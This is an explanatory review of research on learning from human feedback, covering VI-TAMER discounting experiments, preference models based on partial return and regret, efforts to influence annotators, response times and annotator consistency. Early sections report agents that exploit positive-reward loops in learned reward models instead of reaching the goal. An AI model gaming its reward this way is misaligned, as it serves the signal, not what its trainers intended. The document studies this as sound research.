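To test this, Knox and Stone needed an agent that plans ahead while a person is still training it. Their algorithm, VI-TAMER, keeps TAMER's reward model and adds value iteration, a standard planning method. For each state s it stores V(s), an estimate of the total discounted reward from there on, and keeps updating it by the rule

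V(s) ← the highest value, over all actions a, of r̂(s, a) + γV(s′)

where r̂ is the predicted human reward and s′ is the state that action a leads to. The agent then takes the action with the highest r̂(s, a) + γV(s′). With γ = 0 the second term vanishes and VI-TAMER becomes TAMER, as *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also notes. The algorithm has to know in advance where each action leads.

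Workers on Mechanical Turk used VI-TAMER to train "Kermitbot", a simulated robot frog, to find water in a maze of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 steps of 0.8 seconds each. One key gave +1 and another −1, and trainers could press repeatedly for a stronger signal, but they did not know the numbers behind the keys. VI-TAMER updated every square about 40 times per step, so the agent almost always followed the best policy for the rewards it had received so far. If the agent still missed the water, the cause was probably the objective rather than slow learning.

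The session ended when the agent had reached the water five times or after 300 steps. The researchers randomly assigned people to discount factors and kept data from 42 people. All 10 trainers at γ = 0 got the agent to the water five times, compared with 7 of 8 at γ = 0.7, 5 of 10 at γ = 0.9, and 1 of 7 at γ = 1. The groups are small, but the drop from γ = 0 to γ = 0.9 is statistically significant, and the drop from γ = 0 to γ = 1 is much clearer.

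Two thirds of the trainers gave more positive than negative reward. All of them did when the discount factor γ was 0, and five of eight did at γ = 0.7. At 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment than praise. Since the groups were random, trainers must have been reacting to the agent. Either they deliberately changed their method, or they punished more because a wandering agent does more things to punish. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

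In every group where some agents never reached the water, those agents' trainers had the highest ratios of praise to punishment. As γ rose, agents began to fail at lower ratios. The researchers also searched the 42 reward models for loops with net positive reward and found at least one in 35 of them. None of those 35 agents would reliably reach the water if they maximised reward at γ = 1. Half of the trainers who mostly punished had also created such a loop. The seven trainers who created none had all given at least about 1.6 times as much punishment as praise.

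### What the short view gives up

A short-sighted agent next to the goal compares the +1 for entering it with the −0.5 for stepping away, and enters. It never adds up the rewards of the loop, so their total doesn't affect its choice. Learning is also easier, because predicting a person's next reward is an ordinary prediction problem. But the trainer has to teach every move. The agent learns which moves earn praise but not what goal they serve, so it has no basis for choosing another route when the usual one is closed.

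Knox and Stone looked for a way to let the agent keep taking long-term reward into account. The maze task was episodic, meaning that an episode ended when the agent reached the water, and the agent did not count any reward from the next one. They made the task continuing, so that on reaching the water the agent moves straight back to the start and counts the rewards of the next trip too. In the earlier example, an agent that always heads for the goal now earns +1 at every step forever, which at γ = 0.9 is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The loop is still worth 2.11, so the agent goes to the goal.

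The same reasoning applies to any trainer who adds a constant bonus c to the reward at every step. In a task that never ends, this adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so the best policy stays the best. In an episodic task, the longer the agent takes to finish, the more times it collects c.

The maze experiment came out very differently in this endless form. Of the 107 trainers with usable data, those with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 did best, with 19 of 23 getting the agent to the water five times. At γ = 0.9, 14 of 20 succeeded, and none of the differences between discount factors below 1 was significant. At γ = 1, 12 of 23 succeeded, but that setting makes little sense in an endless task, where almost any policy that earns some positive reward has an infinite total reward. Generous trainers no longer did worse, and for discount factors up to 0.9 they did better than the others,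 as one would expect if good behaviour earns praise.

The researchers then tested what the successful agents had learned. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 successful agents found the water from each of ten starting squares off the best route, and 9 found another way when an obstacle blocked that route. Only 1 of 14 got around the obstacle at γ = 0.9, 1 of 12 at γ = 1, and none at discount factors below 0.9. The agents at γ = 0.99 seem to have learned something about where the goal was, although they may also have visited more of the maze during training.

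A continuing task protects against generous reward only when the trainer spreads it evenly across moves. If a trainer praises the moves in some loop more than the moves on the way to the goal, a far-sighted agent should still prefer the loop.

### Why the problem returns in larger tasks

An agent can update all 30 squares of a small maze many times per step. In a large task this is impossible, and most practical algorithms mainly update states near the current one. Knox and Stone tested the effect of this restriction with a second version of VI-TAMER, which repeatedly simulates paths of up to 40 steps from the agent's position and updates only the states along them. They compared the two versions in the continuing maze at γ = 0.99, with a limit of 450 steps. All 22 trainers of the original got the agent to the water ten times, but only 9 of 19 trainers of the new version did. The median time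 to the first arrival rose from 70 steps to 250.

The researchers think praise is again part of the cause. All values start at 0. Praise raises the values of the squares around the agent, while squares it has not yet considered stay at 0, so familiar squares look better than unknown ones. The agent stays near the familiar squares, and the trainer gets no chance to reward those close to the water. Maps of the learned values fit this explanation, since many distant squares were still at 0.

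A common way to make an agent explore is to start all its values high. Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), explained why this works poorly with a live trainer. The agent would try nearly everything, including what the trainer had just punished, and would seem to ignore feedback. The reward model also changes constantly, so an agent that resets its values to a high level after each change loses what it has learned. If it sets them high only once, the effect soon wears off. They later suggested starting from an estimate of the average reward, but did not test this.

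The car experiment gave a similar result when the researchers repeated it as a continuing task, with an algorithm that also favours nearby states. Performance improved at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, by as much as 153 steps per attempt at γ = 0.99. But performance was still much worse at high discount factors than at low ones.

In the last experiment, the maze also contained a pit closer to the start than the water. Punishing everything can work in episodic tasks because it makes the agent hurry to end the episode, but here the quickest way to do that is to reach the pit. The table shows how many trainers got the agent to the water at least ten times in 450 steps, all at γ = 0.99.

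| Task | Agent updates all squares | Agent updates mainly nearby squares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuing | 11 of 15 | 7 of 14 |
| Episodic | 0 of 16 | 4 of 14 |

In the episodic task, the weaker planner did better. Knox and Stone suspect that it was less likely to find the positive circuits that would maximise its reward, so it sometimes reached the water instead.

### Is the trainer at fault?

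Knox and Stone argue that designers should choose a discount factor that suits the way people give reward. Trainers could also avoid the problem by punishing wrong moves harder than they praise right ones, and Knox and Stone accept that instructions and practice might help. But their results support their argument, because trainers of far-sighted agents did punish more and most still failed at γ = 1 when the task was episodic. The garden trainers did not adapt to exploitation either. They created loops without being generous overall, just by praising correct steps along the way, as people naturally do when they use reward to comment on behaviour.

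Such comments can be safely added up only if their zero point is right. Subtracting 1 from both rewards in the earlier example gives 0 for a step towards the goal and −1.5 for a step away. The trainer still prefers the same moves, but the loop now loses reward at every discount factor, so the agent finishes. People have no reason to know that a merely correct move should earn 0, and "good dog" doesn't naturally mean zero. The fault therefore seems to lie more in how the algorithm interprets praise than in how people give it. Knox and Stone allowed for this in 2012, writing in a note to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that this kind of feedback may turn out not to be "reward" in the technical sense.

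MacGlashan and colleagues went further with COACH, which does not sum feedback. They also point out that planning with a learned reward model requires a model of the environment and special handling of the points where a task ends.

Setting γ to 0 does not fully solve the problem either. An agent that looks only one step ahead needs feedback that already takes long-term consequences into account, but some trainers may mean their feedback as ordinary reward. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) compared three algorithms in a simulated grid of 100 squares, using feedback from a formula instead of a person. TAMER did poorly when the feedback was ordinary reward and had difficulty when it was the advantage of each action. Q-learning and a variant of COACH handled both kinds of feedback.

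### Later evidence

The maze and car results come from a single research group. Knox and Stone (2015), the published version of the 2014 article, includes the material of the 2012 and 2013 papers, so those papers are not separate confirmations. The best independent support is the garden research, which used different people and a different task. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) still describes the problem as a risk for agents trained with TAMER but does not test it again. Other work has made far-sighted agents easier to train. In *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019), agents that first learned a reward function from demonstrations needed fewer steps at every discount factor, and the reduction was largest at 0.99.

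A related problem affects agents that learn from comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences in reward, so comparisons between equally long stretches of behaviour do not determine where zero lies on the reward scale. A fitted reward model can therefore assign positive total reward to a loop of behaviour, even though no annotator intended this.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examined this with simulated preferences in 90 small grid worlds. It compared agents that maximised the total learned score with agents that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those 75, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the best loop had a positive total score and whether the right behaviour was to finish the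 task. Adding steps after the end of the task to the comparisons, with their reward fixed at 0, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Chatbot training mostly avoids such loops because it scores each reply separately. Knox and colleagues point out that this amounts to setting γ to 0 across the turns of a conversation. (The γ of 1 in common implementations applies within a single reply.) A chatbot trained this way gains no extra reward by dragging out a conversation. It also gets no credit for benefits that a reply brings several turns later, unless the annotator foresaw them.

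## Experiments on how people choose between two behaviours

An annotator who compares two clips of a robot may see only a second or two of each. One clip can contain more reward while the other leaves the robot in a better position afterwards. Most algorithms are designed as if people count only the reward inside each clip. If people also look ahead, these algorithms will misinterpret even careful and consistent answers.

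### Partial return and regret

The partial return of a stretch of behaviour with n steps is the sum of its rewards:

partial return = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁

Regret also takes account of where the stretch begins and ends. Let V*(s) be the highest total reward that an agent can still collect from state s. If every action has a predictable result, then

regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

The part in brackets is the best total still within reach after the agent has made its moves. An agent that makes no mistakes has a regret of 0, and every mistake raises it. (Both formulas assume a discount factor γ of 1.)

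Suppose a delivery van is five moves from its goal. Each move subtracts 1 from its total reward, reaching the goal adds 50, and collecting a coin adds 1 and makes the coin disappear. The best total from the start is 50 − 5 = 45. The table compares two short paths.

| | Path A | Path B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the van does | Two moves away from the goal, collecting two coins | Two moves towards the goal |
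| Partial return | −2 + 2 = 0 | −2 |
| Best total still within reach | 0 + 43 = 43 | −2 + 47 = 45 |
| Regret | 2 | 0 |

Either partial return or regret can be used in the Bradley–Terry formula. At β = 1, a difference of 2 gives the better option an 88% chance of being chosen, so the partial-return model predicts that 88% of choices will go to A, while the regret model predicts the same share for B.

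The two models make the same predictions when people compare complete attempts at a task from the same starting point, because no reward is left to come. They differ most when the reward arrives late. For example, a clip from the middle of a chess game contains no reward, so the partial-return model scores a brilliant move and a blunder equally.

Partial return and regret also differ when luck plays a part. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it was still a bad decision. The general definition of regret separates the decision from the luck by adding up V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over all the steps, where Q*(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts perfectly afterwards. This difference is the advantage that MacGlashan and colleagues used to explain live feedback, but with the sign reversed and measured against perfect behaviour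 instead of the agent's current policy.

### Which model fits people's choices

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested the two models on Mechanical Turk workers. The task was a larger version of the van example, on a map of 100 squares. Each move cost 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, reaching the destination paid 50, and hitting a sheep cost 50. Participants learned these values as dollar amounts and drove the van themselves. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. The researchers removed people who had not understood the task, which left 1,812 choices by 50 people.

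They measured each model's fit by its average log loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to people's actual choices. A coin flip scores 0.69. The partial-return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% for the actual choice, so the regret model fits better but leaves much unexplained. Even among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people's choices depended on how much each route had improved or worsened the van's position.

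The researchers next tested whether a better model of people leads to a better-trained agent. They divided the choices into training sets of various sizes, learned a reward function from each set under each model, and calculated the best policy for each reward function. With sets of roughly 20 to 90 choices, the regret model produced near-perfect driving more often, although at the smallest size the difference could be due to chance. With about 180 choices or more, both models always produced near-perfect driving.

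The partial-return model did that well only because the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs, in which one route ended early, to fix the zero point of its reward scale. Without this batch, the model led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

There is also a mathematical reason for wanting people to choose by regret. Suppose a safe action pays 0, while a gamble is equally likely to win w or lose 10, so it is worth taking only if w is above 10. An annotator who compares outcomes and never errs will rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, whether w is 9 or 11, so no one can tell from these rankings whether the agent should gamble. An annotator who compares decisions will prefer the safe action when w is 9 and the gamble when w is 11. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited choices made by regret, covering every possible pair, are always enough to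 identify the best policies, while choices made by partial return sometimes are not.

A weakness of the regret model is that it assumes people recognise the best behaviour when they see it. The model still fitted better when the researchers deliberately made the best route hard to find, but participants could see the whole map and knew what everything on it was worth. An annotator watching a robot arm has less information. Regret is also harder to compute, because an algorithm must recompute V* whenever its estimate of the reward changes.

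Newer algorithms also use advantages to learn from comparisons. *PAWS* (2026) tested one on choices by ten people, who gave 500 comparisons for each of two robot tasks. On the door-opening task, one version of the algorithm did significantly better than all six competing methods. A result like this shows that an algorithm can learn from human choices, but not what the people were comparing.

### Changing how people answer

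Partial return is easier to compute, but regret is closer to what people do, so a developer has to give up one advantage or the other. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to get people to choose in the way an algorithm assumes, rather than changing the algorithm. They tested three interventions, again using the delivery van.

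In the first experiment, 39 people saw each route's partial return displayed next to it, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. Each person answered the question "Which shows better behavior?" for 35 to 50 pairs of routes, and nobody told them to use the numbers. Developers could not do this in practice, because calculating either number requires the reward function they want to learn. The experiment was meant to test whether people can be influenced at all.

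The second intervention was training, with ten people per condition and 50 pairs each. One group learned to calculate partial return, called the "score so far". Another learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. When two routes start from the same square, the one with the higher possible final score also has the lower regret. In the earlier example, A has a score so far of 0 and a biggest possible final score of 43, while B has −2 and 45.

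Participants practised the calculation on several routes and then judged six pairs without guidance. The researchers then gave them the rule and a worked example, followed by six pairs with feedback. They also explained how not to choose, telling the partial-return group, for instance, to ignore whether the van looked likely to do well later. Participants finished the training by judging six more pairs with feedback. In the main task, the question also included the rule, for example by asking which path had the highest score so far, while a control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?"

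The third intervention changed only the question, and each condition had nine people. To encourage people to choose by partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage them to choose by regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The control group again said which path they preferred.

The table also includes a follow-up in which people trained on the van and then judged routes in a different game. Each percentage is the share of choices that a model predicts correctly by always picking the route with the higher partial return or the lower regret. The last column compares the rewards that an algorithm learned from each group's choices with those it learned from the control group's.

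| Intervention | Target model | Control group | Influenced group | Learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number displayed | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Number displayed | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
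| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

In all four control groups, regret predicts choices better than partial return does. This repeats the 2022 result with new participants, though largely the same researchers ran both studies.

Showing people the number and training them both had large effects on their choices in the original game. Changing the question moved choices towards partial return by about ten percentage points but had no reliable effect on choices by regret. People may already judge which path reflects better decisions when they say which they prefer, which could explain the lack of a reliable effect for regret.

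The wording of a question can also have unintended effects. In another follow-up with ten people per condition, the map contained tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so a lucky route was not always a well-chosen one. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage them to judge routes by where the van ended up. The question did not reliably have this effect, but it significantly shifted people towards judging by regret, which means judging the decision regardless of luck.

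### Why partial-return training gave poor rewards

Training people to use partial return made their choices fit the model much better, but the algorithm learned worse rewards from those choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write in their conclusion that all the training interventions improved the learned rewards, but their summary table marks this one as having an effect in the wrong direction.

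The researchers attribute the failure to the choice of routes. In the training experiment they generated routes by random moves, to imitate ordinary data collection, which produced too few pairs in which one route reached the goal early. As in 2022, the algorithm needed such pairs to determine the zero point. To check this explanation, they added 50 artificial pairs of this kind, with answers calculated from the true rewards. The partial-return algorithm then produced near-perfect driving more often, whichever group's choices it learned from.

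The missing pairs explain why the algorithm struggled, but not why it did better with the control group's choices, since that group judged the same routes. One possible reason comes from the researchers' earlier work. When people choose by regret but the algorithm assumes they choose by partial return, it learns roughly the advantage of each action, and an agent can act well on that. The partial-return algorithm did learn good rewards from people trained to use regret. Untrained people lean towards regret, so training them to use partial return may have removed this accidental benefit. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have not tested this explanation.

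So even when people match the algorithm's assumption more closely, the comparisons still have to contain the information the algorithm needs.

### Fatigue and the new game

Training is useful in practice only if people can learn the rule in one task and apply it in another where nobody knows the true reward. In the follow-up, participants trained on the van task and then judged behaviour in a new game about a spaceship flying to Earth, with asteroid fields, gold nuggets and different payoffs. Partial-return training carried over to the new game, but regret training did not.

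In a new game, regret is harder to calculate than partial return. Partial return requires adding up a few numbers, but to calculate regret, participants had to find the best route from the end of each path, on an unfamiliar map with new costs, for 50 pairs of paths. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think that learning the harder rule and then a second game overloaded and tired participants.

Their evidence is a survey with answers from 1 to 7. People trained on regret found it harder to stay focused than those trained on partial return (average difficulty 2.4 against 1.2) and rated themselves less able to work out the number (4.6 against 6.0). Yet they agreed with their rule more (6.6 against 4.8), so they don't seem to have rejected it. In the original training experiment, with only one game to learn, the two groups did not differ significantly in focus or confidence.

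This fits a mental-effort explanation, but it is weak evidence of fatigue. An average difficulty of 2.4 is near the easy end of the scale, and each average comes from ten people. The researchers did not report whether participants followed the rule less closely towards the end of the session, which would be a more direct sign of tiredness. Another explanation, which they also mention, is that the control group already agreed with the regret model in 72.9% of choices. In the van game, neither training nor the displayed numbers raised agreement above 76%, so there may have been little room for improvement.

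The learned rewards improved in the new game even though the choices did not fit the regret model any better. The researchers compared the learned rewards using curves on a graph, without a significance test, so the improvement could be noise. They suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition in future, since untrained people already do something similar without arithmetic.

The other results also call for caution because the groups were small. The researchers removed and replaced many participants who failed the comprehension checks, including 33 of 60 in the question experiment. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. People who pass after one kind of training may differ from those who pass after another, even if they were assigned at random. The significance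 tests also count individual choices, which are not independent when the same person makes them. The safest result is the large effects of displaying the numbers, which were tested with about 40 people per condition.

### Does this distort what people want?

All three interventions influence the answers that an algorithm is meant to use to learn what people want. One could object that this corrupts the data, since a developer might get answers that fit the algorithm well but no longer reflect anyone's preferences.

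Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they hold the underlying goal fixed and change only how people turn it into choices. Their experiments do this by design, since every participant learned what each move, coin and sheep was worth before choosing, and the researchers compared the learned rewards with those values. Most of the interventions brought the agent closer to the goal people had learned, which is hard to explain if the interventions had distorted that goal.

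The interventions also seem to have done more than teach people the game better. If better understanding explained the results, choices in the group that understood the game best should have fitted both models best. Instead, in the original game, the partial return and regret models each fitted choices best in the groups steered towards that model.

The reply is less convincing outside the laboratory, where nobody gives annotators a list of payoffs. If people construct their preferences when asked, as Slovic argued, they may have no fixed goal. A question about immediate outcomes could then change what they care about, and developers would have no true reward to check against. Even in the van game, people trained on partial return agreed only moderately with their rule (4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret), so some of them were giving answers they considered wrong.

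Such answers can still be useful if the algorithm interprets them by the same rule, but they can mislead another team that reuses the data and treats them as overall preferences. Leaving the question vague to avoid influencing annotators does not help, because each annotator then chooses a rule and the developer does not find out which. The researchers suggest collecting separate sets of answers under different rules. For example, answers based on partial return would show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while answers based on regret would show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

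The choice between the two preference models currently matters little for most chatbot training, because annotators usually judge one reply at a time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be more useful for language models that make long sequences of decisions.

### What response times reveal

Whichever rule people follow, a choice shows which option they prefer but not by how much. The time they take to decide may indicate how strong the preference is, because people tend to decide quickly when one option is clearly better and slowly when the two are close.

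Psychologists use the drift-diffusion model to describe how people choose between two behaviours. After a short delay for taking in both behaviours, a person gathers evidence about which is better. The evidence drifts towards the better behaviour at a speed equal to the difference in reward, Δ, but random noise pushes it back and forth. The person decides when the evidence for either behaviour reaches a threshold, a. A careful person has a high threshold, so they take longer and make fewer mistakes.

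If people decide this way, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a β of 2a. The model also implies that

Δ/a = (share choosing A − share choosing B) / average decision time

where Δ is the reward of A minus the reward of B. The table shows what the model predicts for a threshold of 1, with time in arbitrary units.

| Difference in reward | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
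| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 0.25 |

When the difference in value between two options grows from 2 to 4, people's choices barely change, but their decision time falls by half. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) confirmed in theory and in simulations based on three real datasets that decision times help most when preferences are strong. When preferences are weak, people's inconsistent choices already show that the options are close, so decision times add little.

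*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) extended the approach to neural networks and to already collected data. The method reduced errors in the learned reward, including in a test with about 500,000 generated images. But a computer model supplied both the choices and the response times in that test, so the result shows what an algorithm could gain if people behaved as the drift-diffusion model predicts.

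Real response times are hard to interpret because a slow answer may come from a close decision, a cautious person or a long text. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce this problem by comparing times only within groups of similar judgements, such as those by the same annotator. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and learns larger reward differences for the faster ones. With simulated times, it matched a standard reward model using 61% to 83% of the data.

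Kaufmann and colleagues then tried the method on MultiPref, a set of comparisons of chatbot answers by 227 crowdworkers, but the real response times did not help. The annotators also explained their choices and rated several qualities of each answer, which may have hidden any link between response time and strength of preference. A simpler annotation task might give better results, but they have not tested one.

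Asking annotators directly whether their preference was "slight" or "clear" helped only a little. With these labels, the algorithm's score on a separate benchmark rose by 0.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Weak preferences may also be unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their judgements three days later, and their "slightly better" answers were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test models.

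The most useful signal in MultiPref was agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair. Treating agreement as a sign of a strong preference raised the benchmark score by 3.0 points, and the algorithm matched the standard method with about 30% fewer pairs. Measuring agreement requires several people to judge every pair, whereas a response time takes no extra effort to record.

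## How consistent annotators are with themselves and each other

Two annotators may choose different answers because they want different things from a chatbot, or because one of them misread an answer or chose almost at random. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to ask the same person the same question twice, but most preference datasets contain only one judgement per person for each pair.

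### How often annotators agree

Early work on language models reported agreement as a plain percentage. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) reports that when people compared summaries, OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on about 73% of pairs and with the hired annotators on about 77%. Ouyang and colleagues reported about 73% agreement among the contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data, and 77% among a second group who had supplied none. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reports only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, who had received little instruction on what counts as helpful or harmless.

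Individual annotators may be more reliable than these agreement rates suggest, provided that they share one idea of what is better and differ only through random error. Two annotators who chose by coin flip would agree 50% of the time. If each instead picks the better answer independently with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 73% then corresponds to a p of 84%, and agreement of 63% to a p of 75%.

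Recent figures are similar. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Researchers often correct such rates for lucky agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

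Agreement corrected for chance was (0.714 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.43, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It was highest for law and regulation (0.50) and lowest for the arts (0.35).

The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels, but that is too low. A model that always picked the report most experts prefer would usually match a single expert more often than two experts match each other, because it would add no errors of its own. If experts split in the same proportion on every pair, the model could match a single expert about 83% of the time. So a reward model can exceed the human agreement rate without using any information that people lack.

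Agreement also depends on the choices annotators are given. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared the same 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. The researchers dropped one person who agreed less with the rest. The other five reached 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. In 63% of their disagreements, one person had called a tie and the other had picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether a difference mattered, and a forced choice would have turned some ties into guesses.

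A ranking can be stable even when annotators show low agreement on single pairs. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), people compared research proposals written by four language models and reached an alpha of only 0.24, but removing any one annotator did not change the order of the models. A reward model is less protected from the same errors because it has to score individual answers, whereas a ranking of four models averages over many judgements.

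### Why annotators diverge

*Diverging Preferences* (Michael Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined disagreements between annotators in existing preference datasets and sorted the causes into four groups: unclear tasks, differences in response style, refusals to answer, and annotation errors. Most of the disagreements did not fit the usual assumption that disagreement is noise. If a user asks for "a poem about spring", for example, one annotator may reasonably expect four lines and another forty.

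In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl and colleagues (2025) compared annotators to judges, who need discretion when legal principles conflict or don't settle a case. The principles annotators are supposed to apply, such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm", often conflict too, so an annotator has to decide which one counts for more. Usually nobody checks whether different annotators decide this the same way.

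Barbara Plank, in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement" because two different labels can both be right. Harvey, Koenecke and colleagues (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 works on annotation quality and interviewed ten members of annotation teams. They traced annotation problems to error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. Problems that look the same in the data can need different remedies. More training may reduce errors, for example, but it won't help with a question that nobody could answer from the material provided.

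*Who and What?* (2026), a statistical analysis of labelled texts, suggests that much of this variation comes from how particular people react to particular items, rather than from annotators' characteristics or the items alone. A developer may therefore be unable to account for it by balancing annotators' backgrounds.

Published papers often leave out information that readers need to judge how consistent annotators were. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) assessed how language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025 reported human annotation. Papers frequently described recruitment and the amount of annotation, but often omitted training, pay and agreement values.

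### Asking the same person twice

If all annotators had the same preferences and made only random errors, at the same rate, they would agree with their own earlier judgements of a pair as often as with a colleague's. Higher self-agreement suggests lasting differences between people in what they want or how they understand the question.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten people who repeated some of their comparisons after three days preferred the same chatbot answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", but the sample is so small that this gap could be due to chance. The true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from the high fifties to the high seventies. People could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change, so this measure is slightly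 stricter than one based on forced choices.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports how consistently two annotators labelled uses of antithesis, a figure of speech that sets one idea against another, in research papers. The researchers hid 80 repeated items among the rest. One annotator gave the same label both times in 61 cases (76%) and the other in 67 (84%).

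These rates of self-agreement are in the same range as agreement between people, so much of the disagreement between people may come from each person's own inconsistency. But the tasks and scales differ, and neither study measured both kinds of agreement on the same comparisons of chatbot answers. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

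### The audit of PRISM and PluriHarms

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether annotators' responses express preferences at all before working out how to combine them. They tried to measure annotators' self-consistency in two public datasets. In PRISM, people talked to chatbots and scored the replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100.

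Neither dataset was designed to test consistency, so the researchers looked for similar prompts. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of lists, which is 1 when two prompts are identical. They kept pairs that the same person had rated and whose similarity was at least 0.90 in PRISM or 0.70 in PluriHarms. If the person's two ratings differed by 15 points or more, they counted the pair as inconsistent.

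| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Pooled rate | Median annotator's rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

The median PRISM annotator has an inconsistency rate almost three times the pooled one. This is odd but possible, because the pooled rate counts every pair once, while the median counts every person once. For example, if one annotator had 4 inconsistencies in 80 pairs and ten others each had 1 in their 2 pairs, the pooled rate would be 14% and the median 50%.

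A likelier explanation is that the two PRISM figures come from different sets of pairs. The appendix describes a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs above the same threshold, and 54.9% of them are inconsistent, which is close to the median of 56.4%. It also quotes an earlier draft in which only 26.55% of PRISM annotators had any inconsistent pair. If that figure refers to the 683 pairs, the median annotator's rate in that set must be zero. Ghafouri and colleagues do not explain the gap, so there is reason to be cautious about their statement that a typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of similar pairs.

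If the larger pool's rate measured people changing their minds, it should fall as the prompts become more alike, but it is 54.0% when the threshold is 0.60 and 54.8% when the prompts must be identical. PRISM shows people replies from several models to the same opening message, so many pairs with identical prompts probably contain different replies, which may deserve different scores. Even in the smaller set, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 of those 135 had identical replies.

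The choice of cut-off matters as well. People who use the whole scale will have more differences of 15 points than people who stay near the middle. When the researchers counted only differences larger than twice a person's usual spread, the PRISM rate fell from 54.0% to 21.2% and the PluriHarms rate from 37.3% to 14.7%. (Both calculations used a similarity threshold of 0.60.)

### The same request in different words

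The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of requests. The researchers expected the two requests to get different scores in four of these pairs, for instance because one asked for more graphic detail. Those four pairs supply 392 of the observations. In about 106 of the 392, the annotator rated the worse request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought a careful person should, but these cases still count towards the 35.7%.

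The other three pairs are a better test because the researchers judged the two requests in each pair to be equivalent. The two scores differed by 15 points or less in 70.8% of 281 observations, by 16 to 30 in 12.5% and by more than 30 in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

| Pair | Over 30 points apart | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording |
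| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding reactor safety | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

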